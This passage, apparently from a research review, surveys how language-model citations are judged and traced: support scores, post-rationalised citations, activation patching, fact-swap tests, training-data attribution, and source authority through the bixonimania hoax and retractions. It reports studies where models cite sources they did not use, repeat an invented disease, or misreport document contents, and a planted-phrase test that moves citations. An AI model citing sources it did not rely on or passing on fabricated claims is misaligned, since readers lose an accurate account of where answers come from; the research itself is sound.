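Claude Opus 4.8, a prompted language model, avoided the worst failures, scoring between 0.731 and 0.918 on the four datasets, including 0.878 on LFQA. It beat all eight scorers on *ExpertQA*. But it cost about 100 times as much, could give different answers to the same prompt, and produced no usable score for 72 of 480 items. Counting those items as 0.5 lowered its results slightly, to between 0.708 and 0.892.

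Ding and colleagues also had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items as attributable or not. Cohen's kappa was 0.832 between the two models but about 0.47 between the models and people. On the search engine answers, the models agreed with each other more (0.90) but still differed from the human verdicts.

The models may have been right in some of these cases, since human verdicts also contain errors, as the re-judging by Thakur and colleagues showed. The people who judged the search engine answers had seen whole web pages, while the two models saw only extracts, which may explain why the models agreed with each other and not with the people. But two models can agree on a wrong verdict as easily as on a right one, so a second language model is weak confirmation of the first, especially on hard material. On *ExpertQA*, the two models matched the human labels only 58% and 63% of the time.

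### Anchoring the scores on human verdicts

AUROC measures only how well a judge ranks items. Someone still has to choose a cut-off for calling a citation unsupported, and two judges that rank equally well can have very different cut-offs. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 208 scientific claims with human verdicts. A small model called AttrScore had an AUROC of 0.88 and an entailment classifier had 0.90, but at their usual cut-offs, AttrScore accepted 90% of the supported claims and the classifier accepted 25%.

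They then ran five judges on the same cited answers from systems that summarise research papers. The strictest judge flagged three to six times as many citations as unsupported as the most lenient judge did, with rates ranging from about 3% to about 18%. When one judge flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. Goo and colleagues conclude that two published rates are comparable only if they come from the same judge and procedure. This would also apply to the conflicting results for deep research agents.

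They attribute much of the rise to strict judges rejecting good citations. That seems right, but the error rates from the test don't apply directly to real answers. A judge that rejected 75% of supported citations everywhere would have flagged at least 75% of these, and the actual figure was 18%. The citations in real answers were presumably easier to recognise as supported than the claims in the test.

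Their remedy is to set the cut-off using human verdicts, with a method called split conformal prediction. Start with *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, and sort them by the automatic judge's score, from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − *α* of unsupported citations, take as the cut-off the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and flag every new citation that scores no higher. With 99 known bad citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. If a new bad citation is like the known ones, it is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible positions among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the 90th. This works even with a mediocre judge, though a worse judge will also flag more good citations. In a test on questions about research papers, the method caught the promised 90%.

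The guarantee holds only if new bad citations resemble those used to set the cut-off. In that test, the bad examples were other passages from the same paper, which are fairly easy to recognise as irrelevant. When Goo and colleagues applied the same cut-off to claims that people had judged unsupported by an on-topic passage, it caught only 37% of them. Setting a new cut-off with these harder examples restored the guarantee but left more citations for people to review. A hospital or security team that wanted such a guarantee would therefore need people to judge examples of its own system's mistakes.

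### What a support score can show

Readers can use a good support score to judge how often a link will confirm the sentence it follows. Some evidence suggests that supported claims also tend to be more accurate. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) sorts claims by whether the cited pages support them, only uncited search results do, or neither does. Claims supported by neither were less factual than the rest, but those supported only by uncited results were nearly as factual as those with good citations (3.33 against 3.47 for ChatGPT). Low coverage therefore doesn't by itself show that a system made things up, since it may have left out links it could have given.

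But a support score doesn't measure truth. Goo and colleagues showed this by testing their judge on medical studies, where it had to decide whether the answer to the research question was yes or no. Its agreement with the right answers was close to zero (a kappa of 0.02), as they expected, because it had only ever compared claims with passages. The score doesn't reflect where the passage came from either. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated, and a sentence that repeats such a page accurately gets a full score. The score also doesn't show whether the model used the page. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source.

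## Whether the model used the source it cites

Whether a source supports an output is a different question from whether the model used that source to produce it. Researchers study the two questions mostly in separate fields, and both fields call their subject "attribution".

### Two things called attribution

Worledge and colleagues call the two relations corroborative and contributive attribution. A corroborative attribution is a source that supports the statement. It can be any document, including one the model never trained on, and whether it supports the statement doesn't depend on which model wrote the statement. The "according to" test checks for this kind of attribution. A contributive attribution is a source in the training data that affected the output, meaning the model would have written something else if it had trained on everything except that source.

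To make "something else" precise, let *y* be the model's answer and *s* a source. Let *y′* be the answer of a second model, trained on the same data without *s*. Then

$$\text{contribution}(s, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y' \text{ does not support } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose someone asks for the diameter of the moon and the model answers "3,475 kilometers". An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer, even if the page appeared after the model was trained. A page in the training data contributed to the answer if the model, retrained without that page, would no longer give the figure. If the retrained model would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", the page contributed, but if it would answer "3,475,000 meters", the page did not, because only the units have changed.

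This definition gives an awkward result for common facts. Thousands of web pages give the moon's diameter, and removing any one of them would not change the model's answer. So no single page counts as contributing, although the model must have learned the figure from some of them. The same problem arises with retrieved passages.

### Right for the wrong reason

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues adapted the idea of contribution to retrieved documents in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

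1. The document is among those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal influence on the statement.

Some researchers use "faithful" for the second condition alone. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), for example, uses the word to mean only that a cited source supports the claim.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany. The system has retrieved one document that begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and another that praises Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin". If it took the answer from the first document and cites that document, the citation is faithful. If it produced "Berlin" from parametric memory and then cited the first document because it matched, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. A model that matches words carelessly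 might wrongly cite the night-life document. The user can catch that error by reading the document, but can't tell the first two cases apart.

Wallat and colleagues propose two checks that a faithful citation should pass. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or rely on other evidence or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should not change unless the answer does.

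### Moving a citation with a few words

They ran the second check on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers:

1. The model answered real search-engine questions with five Wikipedia passages in view, and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it onto the end of a different document.
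3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its passages.
4. If the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

When the altered document was chosen at random, the model cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents the search had returned but the model had not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

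The 57% figure is easy to misread, partly because the paper's summary presents it as a share of "the citations". It measures how often one model, Command R+, cited the altered document in a test designed to trigger that error, and ordinary documents contain no planted phrases. It also excludes the 30% to 37% of cases in which the phrase did not reappear. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered document in addition to the right one.

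Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They counted every case, whether or not the phrase reappeared, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to displace the old one. On the same collection of questions, their rates were mostly far lower:

| Document that received the phrase | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
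|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 12% | 11% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 57% | 14% |
| Cited for something else | 55% | 13% |

The last figure for Qwen is based on only 69 cases. The rate for retrieved but uncited documents was 9% and 15% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on questions about web text.

Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cited the same documents without a planted phrase, which the original study had not done. This comparison matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. If a citation anywhere in the new answer counts, the model cites these documents 79% to 90% of the time with a planted phrase and 100% of the time without one. The table counts a citation only if it is on the matching sentence.

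In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Wallat and colleagues infer from such cases that the model answered from memory and looked for a source afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan mention another possible explanation, which is that the altered document does contain the words, so a model told to answer from the documents might just be following instructions. But the "according to" test counts against this explanation. The new citation is wrong because a few stray words at the end of a plot summary don't make it a source on a film's cast.

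A wrong citation still doesn't reveal where the answer came from. The model could have taken Ledger's name from the article about him both times and then placed the marker by matching words. The experiments show that matching words can move a citation, which makes citations weak evidence that the model used the source, but they don't show how often the model answered from memory. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the planted phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would mean examining the model's internal states.

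Besides planted phrases, a page's layout can affect whether a model cites it. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied a much larger model, GPT-5.4, using 113 pairs of web pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair in two versions, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. The version with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer, while the total number of citations did not rise. When they reran a sample of identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. They do not claim to have measured whether the model used the pages, but a citation marker that depends on layout and chance can't be a good record of that use.

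### Looking inside a model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to study how a model arrives at a citation. They gave Llama a short document and a simple question, with instructions to cite only what came from the document. They asked each question twice, first with the relevant document and then with an unrelated fact that had the same sentence structure. In one example, they asked for Uganda's capital, and the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda."

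They then copied some of the numbers that the model computes at a particular layer and word from one run into the other. This technique is called activation patching. Let *d* be the strength of the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. The effect of copying numbers from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

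A score of 1 means that the copied numbers fully restored the preference for a citation, and 0 means that they had no effect.

The most telling result was that changing the numbers at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss think the model marks a name in the question that also appears in the document, and that later layers use this mark to make a citation more or less likely. The numbers at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. The researchers had expected those numbers to be critical if the citation depended on the model having taken its answer from the document.

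Amplifying the relevant components by 20% made the model add over 90% of the citations it had missed, while leaving its answers almost unchanged. This suggests that answering and citing are at least partly separate processes. On harder questions that needed several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

The study covers one small model, and the detailed analysis used questions that all had the same sentence pattern. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't tell whether it used the document. The test may also exaggerate how shallow the cue is. The irrelevant documents were random facts, presumably about other subjects, so a matching name was a very reliable sign that the document contained the answer. A document that matched the name but lacked the answer, such as one about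 Uganda's coffee exports, would have tested whether the name alone is enough.

### Changing the facts

The other check, changing the cited fact, is a more direct test of where an answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran it on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. When a value, typically a date, appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, they replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

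By this measure, 1.2% of answers from the smallest model came from memory, compared with 13.3% from the largest and 15.7% from Llama-3.1-8B. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers. In an early version of the test, the share of answers attributed to memory was roughly twice as high because the passages' titles were left unedited. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then have text about 2029, so a model that took the year from the title seemed to be answering from memory.

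The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model may have taken the date from the original passage and still reject one that is 150 years out, so the test partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible source. The test can also credit the passage for an answer that came from the model's memory. The same model could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, yet it gave the false value in 191 of those cases, so its original answers there might have come from either memory or the passage.

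In about a quarter of cases, the largest model reported the false value from the passages, but also gave the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong. These replies are the most useful to a reader. Abbas and colleagues count them as answers from the passages.

They also found that automatic support checkers could not tell which answers came from memory. They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, but no passage in this test agreed, because they had removed the original value from all of them. The checkers were entailment classifiers that missed the wrong date, and a better checker would probably catch it. Their conclusion holds for ordinary use, where memory and passage usually agree and the passage supports the sentence whether or not the model used it.

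Evidence on larger models is mixed, and it concerns answers more than citations. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), researchers told eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer only from a document that contained a wrong answer. The models followed the document 95% to 99% of the time. But in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model was given official-sounding documents with conflicting claims and reported their contents as written in only 66.7% of cases. When it reasoned step by step first, the figure fell to 10.3%, and the model often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

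Memory can also shape an answer when the source isn't in the context. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced a closely related paper among the documents they gave to six AI systems. Hedging in the answers fell by 47 percentage points when the system could not recall the missing paper, but by only 14 when it could. The documents given to a system are therefore not the only influence on its answer.

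### Tracing an answer to passages

Some tools try to measure how much each retrieved passage contributed to an answer. The simplest method removes one passage at a time and records how much less probable the original answer becomes. For a question *x*, an answer *y*, a set of passages *C* and one passage *c*, the influence of *c* is

$$\text{influence}(c) = \log p(y \mid x, C) - \log p(y \mid x, C \setminus \{c\})$$

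A popular tool called ContextCite removes many random combinations of passages and fits a simple formula to the results.

Suppose a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 when it has two documents and 0.98 when the one that names Germany's capital is removed. That document's influence is log(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01. A document about gardening would score about the same. The low score correctly indicates that the model didn't need the document, but not whether the model used it anyway.

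Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four such methods on models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model extra training on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked it questions with six passages in view, three from those documents and three from other documents. After the extra training, the methods ranked the same passages differently. When the researchers adapted the methods to label whether each passage was covered by the model's memory, the best got 52% right, against 50% for guessing. However, those labels record what the model had trained on, which doesn't show which passages it used, since it could have used any of the six in view.

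Abbas and colleagues got better results by looking only at the disputed value and comparing the model's predictions for it with and without the passages. Their method had an average AUROC of 0.79, against about 0.61 for removing single passages. But it mainly detects whether the model could have answered without help. At best, 45% of the answers it flagged had come from memory, so most of the warnings would be false. Outsiders often can't apply such methods to commercial models, because companies typically don't expose the probabilities, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains.

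Without probabilities, one can still remove a passage and see whether the text of the answer changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) did this in *ProvenAI* with a small model and a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. One cited passage had little effect, while seven uncited ones counted as influential. This result is weaker than it sounds because the threshold for "influential" is normally the median score, which labels about half of the passages influential by design, and the score also counts mere changes of wording.

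### Tracing an answer to training data

Finding contributive sources by the strict definition would mean retraining the model once for every source, which takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers use estimates. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) tested one such method on a model with 8 billion parameters. It beat earlier methods of the same kind at finding training texts that influenced the model's predictions, but an ordinary keyword search was still better at finding texts that stated the fact. The two sets of texts overlapped more as models improved, but still only partly. For instance, a page about the diameters of other moons might make a model more likely to answer in kilometres without stating our own moon's diameter.

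In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model slightly towards its own answer and slightly away from it. They then measure which training texts the model predicts better or worse.

Other tools look for training text that resembles the answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds word-for-word matches between an answer and several trillion tokens of training data in about 4.5 seconds. It works for the OLMo models, whose training data is open to search. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have written something else without them. Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found in tests that renaming the variables in computer code broke long matches into short fragments that many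 files shared. The method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead finds training texts with a similar meaning, but it does not estimate the effect of removing a text.

These methods can disagree about the same answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about influence. A publisher and an AI company in a copyright dispute would both have a reason to do so.

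### When use matters

A patient who wants to check one sentence about paracetamol needs to know only whether the cited source supports it. If the hospital's leaflet sets the limit at 4 grams for adults of her weight, it does not matter whether the model took the figure from the leaflet. Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim that did not come from it. That seems wrong for a single check, because the hospital had its own reasons for setting the limit, and they are just as good if the model ignored the leaflet.

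The worry that a model didn't use the source it cites is stronger when sources conflict. Suppose a search returns five leaflets, four with a new, lower limit and one with the old limit. A model can write the old limit from memory and cite the one leaflet that agrees, so the patient never learns about the other four. However, a model that really used the outdated leaflet would mislead her in the same way. The remedy in both cases is to compare the answer with everything the search returned, which doesn't require knowing what the model used.

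Whether the model used the source matters more to someone who has to predict answers that nobody has checked. Suppose a hospital tests its chatbot on 500 questions and finds that the leaflets support nearly every answer. If the leaflets change, that score will hold only if the chatbot relies on them. The hospital can test this without access to the model's internals by changing the limit in a test copy of the leaflet and asking again. The new limit should be plausible, such as 3 grams, because a model might not repeat a limit of 40 grams even if it normally relies on the leaflet.

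Anyone repairing the system also needs to know where its answer came from. If a wrong dose came from a misprint in a leaflet, correcting the leaflet will fix it. If the dose came from the model's memory, correcting the leaflet may have no effect, and the developers will have to change the instructions or the model, or block answers that the leaflets don't support.

Payment for sources raises the same issue. Worledge and colleagues mention paying people whose work is in the training data as a use for contributive attribution, and publishers might want similar payments when a chatbot retrieves their pages. Counting citations would be a poor way to calculate these payments. If Selvam and Ghosh's results hold more widely, some publishers could earn more just by adding headings and lists.

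## Supported does not mean true: what makes a source authoritative

A model can take a sentence straight from the source it cites, the sentence can pass the "according to" test, and it can still be false. True sentences can also fail the test. Every cited sentence therefore falls into one of four cells:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Source supports it | "Adults who weigh 50 kilograms or more can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours", citing a leaflet that sets this limit | "Blue light can cause bixonimania", citing a 2024 paper about this disease, which doesn't exist |
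| Source doesn't support it | "The New York subway opened in late 1904", citing a page that gives only the year | "Adults can take up to 6 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours", citing a leaflet that sets the limit at 4 |

Support scores measure whether cited pages back up a chatbot's sentences, but readers want the sentences to be true. Suppose the cited pages fully support 90% of the sentences and are right about 90% of those. Then 81% of the sentences are both supported and true, and 9% are supported but false. A reader who checks every link will catch none of that 9%, because each page agrees with the sentence that cites it.

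### Why the definition leaves out source quality

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their definition of attribution. They listed it, along with fluency, as something other measures should cover, and they avoided "absolute judgments" about whether a statement is factual. Their definition treats the source as a reference, and they note that a working system may select its sources for trustworthiness.

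Judging support separately from truth is useful because a rater can judge support by comparing two texts, whereas finding out whether a drug works may take a new clinical trial. People who distrust a politician's memoirs can still agree with the politician's admirers about what is in them. A single combined score would also hide whether an error began in the source or in the chatbot.

But treating the source as a reference suited their tests, in which someone had already chosen the Wikipedia passage or news article, whereas a search product chooses its own pages. If its developers tune it to raise a support score, an obscure page that agrees with the answer counts as much as a national guideline. Readers may also take a link as a recommendation. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, suspect that when checking takes a lot of effort, just seeing citations makes people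 stop looking. So a support score alone is poor evidence that a system's answers are reliable, though it still makes sense to measure support separately.

### A disease invented to test chatbots

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted a clear example to show her students how language models pick up information. She recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she made up an eyelid condition called bixonimania and mentioned it online. She also invented a researcher and a university because she expected both to make the disease more credible to an AI system.

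The hoax was easy to spot. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The team posted two preprints, papers published online without peer review. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Other clues take a little more knowledge to notice. The "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and some participants have skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. Two of the references are dated 2023 and have bixonimania in their titles, although the team first used the word in March 2024.

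The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026) and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* give most of the dates and replies:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The team publishes blog posts about bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot calls it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" |
| Late April 2024 | The team posts the first preprint |
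| 27 April 2024 | The search engine Perplexity gives a prevalence of one in 90,000 |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, mentions bixonimania as real |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Google's Gemini also replied that excessive exposure to blue light causes the condition, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it.

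The blog posts alone were enough to produce the error, because Copilot's reply came before either preprint. Osmanovic Thunström had thought the posts were too few to matter, and had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out. She presents the case mainly as one about training data, but a month is very little time for a blog post to get into a new model. Copilot and Perplexity search the web while answering, so they more likely found the posts that way. If so, grounding caused the error, because the only pages that explain a newly invented word are by the people who invented it.

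The case shows that a few posts can get an invented disease into medical answers, but the published accounts don't report how often chatbots repeated the claim. Some of the replies were to questions that named bixonimania. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

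The "according to" test would not have stopped Gemini's sentence, because it agrees with the second preprint, which attributes the condition to prolonged exposure to blue light. A careful reader of the whole preprint would notice the made-up participants and dismiss it, but a system that retrieves only the abstract gets neither that phrase nor the funders. Someone committing serious fraud would also leave out these obvious clues.

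Some researchers missed them too. In the *Cureus* paper *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. In their discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made the disease look better established to language models. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content" 23 months after posting it.

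### Who confers authority, and on which claims

Peng and Feng separate three questions about a citation in a health answer: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's situation and the decision at hand. They argue that the usual display of links often answers only the first question, and not always reliably. The bixonimania preprint exists and supports Gemini's sentence, but it isn't good enough to rely on. Peng and Feng judge whether a source is good enough by the study's design, how current it is, which population it covers and the authority of the institution behind it. They haven't tested their framework on users.

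An institution can't give itself authority. A medical regulator gets it from the law, and a journal article gets some from the reviewers who examined it. A preprint gets almost none, and Osmanovic Thunström calls preprints academia's "tabloids". The outward signs of authority are much easier to get, since anyone can write an abstract, name a university and report a small p-value.

A document can also be more authoritative on some claims than on others. Before its retraction, the paper by Banchhor and colleagues was a reasonable source on the 250 patients they had examined, 219 of whom had a form called constitutional. It was worthless on bixonimania, because for that they relied only on someone else's paper. Research papers are generally most authoritative on what their authors did and observed, and least authoritative on background taken from other work. A drug company is a good source on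 what is in its tablets but a poor one on whether they work better than a rival's. A security database may be reliable on which software has a flaw but not on who is exploiting it.

Many panels that write medical guidelines use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence from a set of studies as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have design flaws, contradict each other, involve too few patients or differ from the case at hand, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating if, for instance, the effect is very large.

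A guideline panel rates the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome. The same trials can provide high-certainty evidence that a drug relieves pain but very little evidence about a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. The panel also grades its recommendation separately from the evidence. It may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the illness is deadly and there is no alternative. A chatbot that turns "strongly recommended" into "strong evidence shows" misreports the guideline, even though it cites an excellent source.

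GRADE mostly assumes that the studies took place. The bixonimania preprint describes a randomised trial, so its evidence would start at high certainty. A panel that took the preprint at face value would lower the rating because it is a single small study, but GRADE has no step for checking that the patients exist.

### Grading the source and the report

Intelligence analysts expect some of their sources to lie. Their usual scale, often called the Admiralty code, has a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of the particular report:

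| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Analysts assign the letter and the number independently. A trusted informant who passes on a wild rumour might get B5, and an unknown caller whose story three independent witnesses confirm might get F1. A single "quality score" for a web page can't represent either case.

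Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes an event in Cambridge where four people presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. One speaker was an actor posing as a climate researcher, and another was a real researcher who had falsified her results. The audience suspected these two less than the two honest speakers. One honest speaker's results seemed too good to be true, and the other worked in galactic archaeology, which one listener thought "too cool a name to exist". One event with four speakers can't show how people judge in general, but it shows why a grade should rest on a track record and other evidence instead of presentation.

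A grade of 1 requires confirmation from sources that are independent of each other. By the end of 2024, a search for bixonimania could return blog posts, two preprints and a peer-reviewed paper, all of which went back to one team. Peng and Feng warn that agreement among several AI systems may be no better as confirmation, because the systems can draw on the same pages. They note that direct evidence of this for health questions is limited.

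Doubts about a source can also spread to all of its reports. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research, reported that a journal had retracted a case report that its author, Basalilah, later admitted was fake. The journal also retracted five other case reports by Basalilah, explaining in an email published by Retraction Watch (2025) that it could "no longer support the validity" of the corresponding author's submissions. Basalilah insists that the five are "real, credible and valid" and that the journal found no mistakes in them. The journal had lost confidence in Basalilah as a source, while Basalilah was defending the individual reports. The journal's decision seems reasonable, because readers of a report on a single patient have little to go on except the author's word.

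### When authority runs out

By June 2025, the Retraction Watch database listed more than 60,000 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025). A retraction doesn't always mean a finding is false. *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted a paper on a trial of Long COVID treatments because it left out one drug's dosing information, and published a corrected version the same day, as Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial* explains. A chatbot that cites the retracted version should switch to the corrected one rather than drop the trial.

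Language models are bad at recalling retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The articles had attracted a lot of attention online, and the retractions were at least nine months older than the models' training data, so the models could have learned of them. The models recognised only 18%, 16% and 12% of the retractions, and all three missed 125 of the articles.

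When the models received the full text of articles from eight journals, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. One of these answers included an invented retraction notice, with accusations of plagiarism and the names of the papers supposedly copied.

When a model wrongly answered that an article still stood, its explanation was often that the text it had received did not mention a retraction. This suggests that the models relied more on the text than on their memory. Three articles in the second collection had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when the models had the full text, they recognised these articles as retracted in eight of nine cases. A fairly simple remedy is therefore for the system to look up an article's current status and give it to the model along with the text. Retrieving the article isn't enough, because old copies circulate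 without the retraction notice, such as copies of the *Cureus* paper saved before March 2026.

### Ranking the sources that support a statement

Worledge and colleagues give a formal version of the idea that some supporting sources are better than others. Let *z* be a statement together with the question it answers, and let *v*(*z*, *s*) measure how well a source *s* supports it. They add a relevance function *ρ*(*z*, *s*), which gives each source a score from 0 to 1. The sources that the system may cite are then

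$$\{\, s : v(z,s) \ge \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \rho(z,s) \ge r \,\}$$

where *α* is the cut-off for support and *r* is the cut-off for relevance. If two sources both support the statement, the one with the higher *ρ* is the better attribution. Fact-checkers might give trustworthy sources a higher score than questionable ones, and someone writing a report might put primary sources above secondary ones.

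Suppose a hospital leaflet, a newspaper and a forum post all support a dose limit of 4 grams, and their relevance scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If *r* is 0.5, the system can cite the leaflet or the newspaper, and it should prefer the leaflet. Because *ρ* depends on the statement as well as the source, the newspaper could score higher on a question about yesterday's election. The score can also change over time, since Worledge and colleagues treat the time when a question is asked as part of the question.

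When every source is bad, the cut-off matters more than the ranking, because a ranking always has a top entry. In April 2024, the top entry for bixonimania would have been one of the hoaxers' own pages. A system with a cut-off could have told the user that no page met it.

Worledge and colleagues leave it to each application to decide who assigns the scores and where to set *r*. A more serious gap in the formula is that *ρ* compares only sources that support the statement. If four of five leaflets give a new dose limit, those four don't support a statement giving the old limit, so the comparison leaves them out. To avoid this, a system also has to search for good sources that contradict the statement.

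### When good sources disagree

Sometimes that search finds authoritative sources that disagree. Under American guidelines since 2017, high blood pressure starts at 130/80. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guidelines put it at 140/90. A patient whose doctor measures 135/85 has high blood pressure according to the American guidelines but not the European ones. Both statements are true when attributed to their guidelines, but without the attribution they contradict each other.

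The answer has to name its source in the text, preferably with the date. If the source appears only as a marker at the end of the sentence, "You have high blood pressure" looks like a plain fact, and only a user who follows the link will learn that it depends on an American threshold. The answer can also explain what the disagreement is about. Here the two bodies set different thresholds, but they may still agree about what a pressure of 135/85 does to the arteries. It also helps to say which guideline doctors use where the patient lives.

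Naming a bad source does not make it acceptable. "According to a 2024 preprint, blue light causes bixonimania" accurately reports the preprint, but a reader would assume that the chatbot had some reason to mention it. An answer should set two sources side by side only if both are good enough to cite alone. If one has replaced the other, as a new edition of a guideline does, the answer should give the current version and perhaps mention the change.

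### How models choose between sources

Left to themselves, models do favour some kinds of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and things. A model received two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between the two answers. The researchers then named an invented source for each table, for example a civil registry for one and a social media user for the other. If *A* is the answer in the registry's table, the model's preference for the registry is

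$$p(A \mid \text{sources named}) - p(A \mid \text{sources not named})$$

The subtraction removes any liking the model already had for one of the answers. The researchers also presented each pair in both orders.

Across the models, government sources were given the most weight, followed by newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government sources and newspapers over both groups of individuals. All 13 gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and to accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

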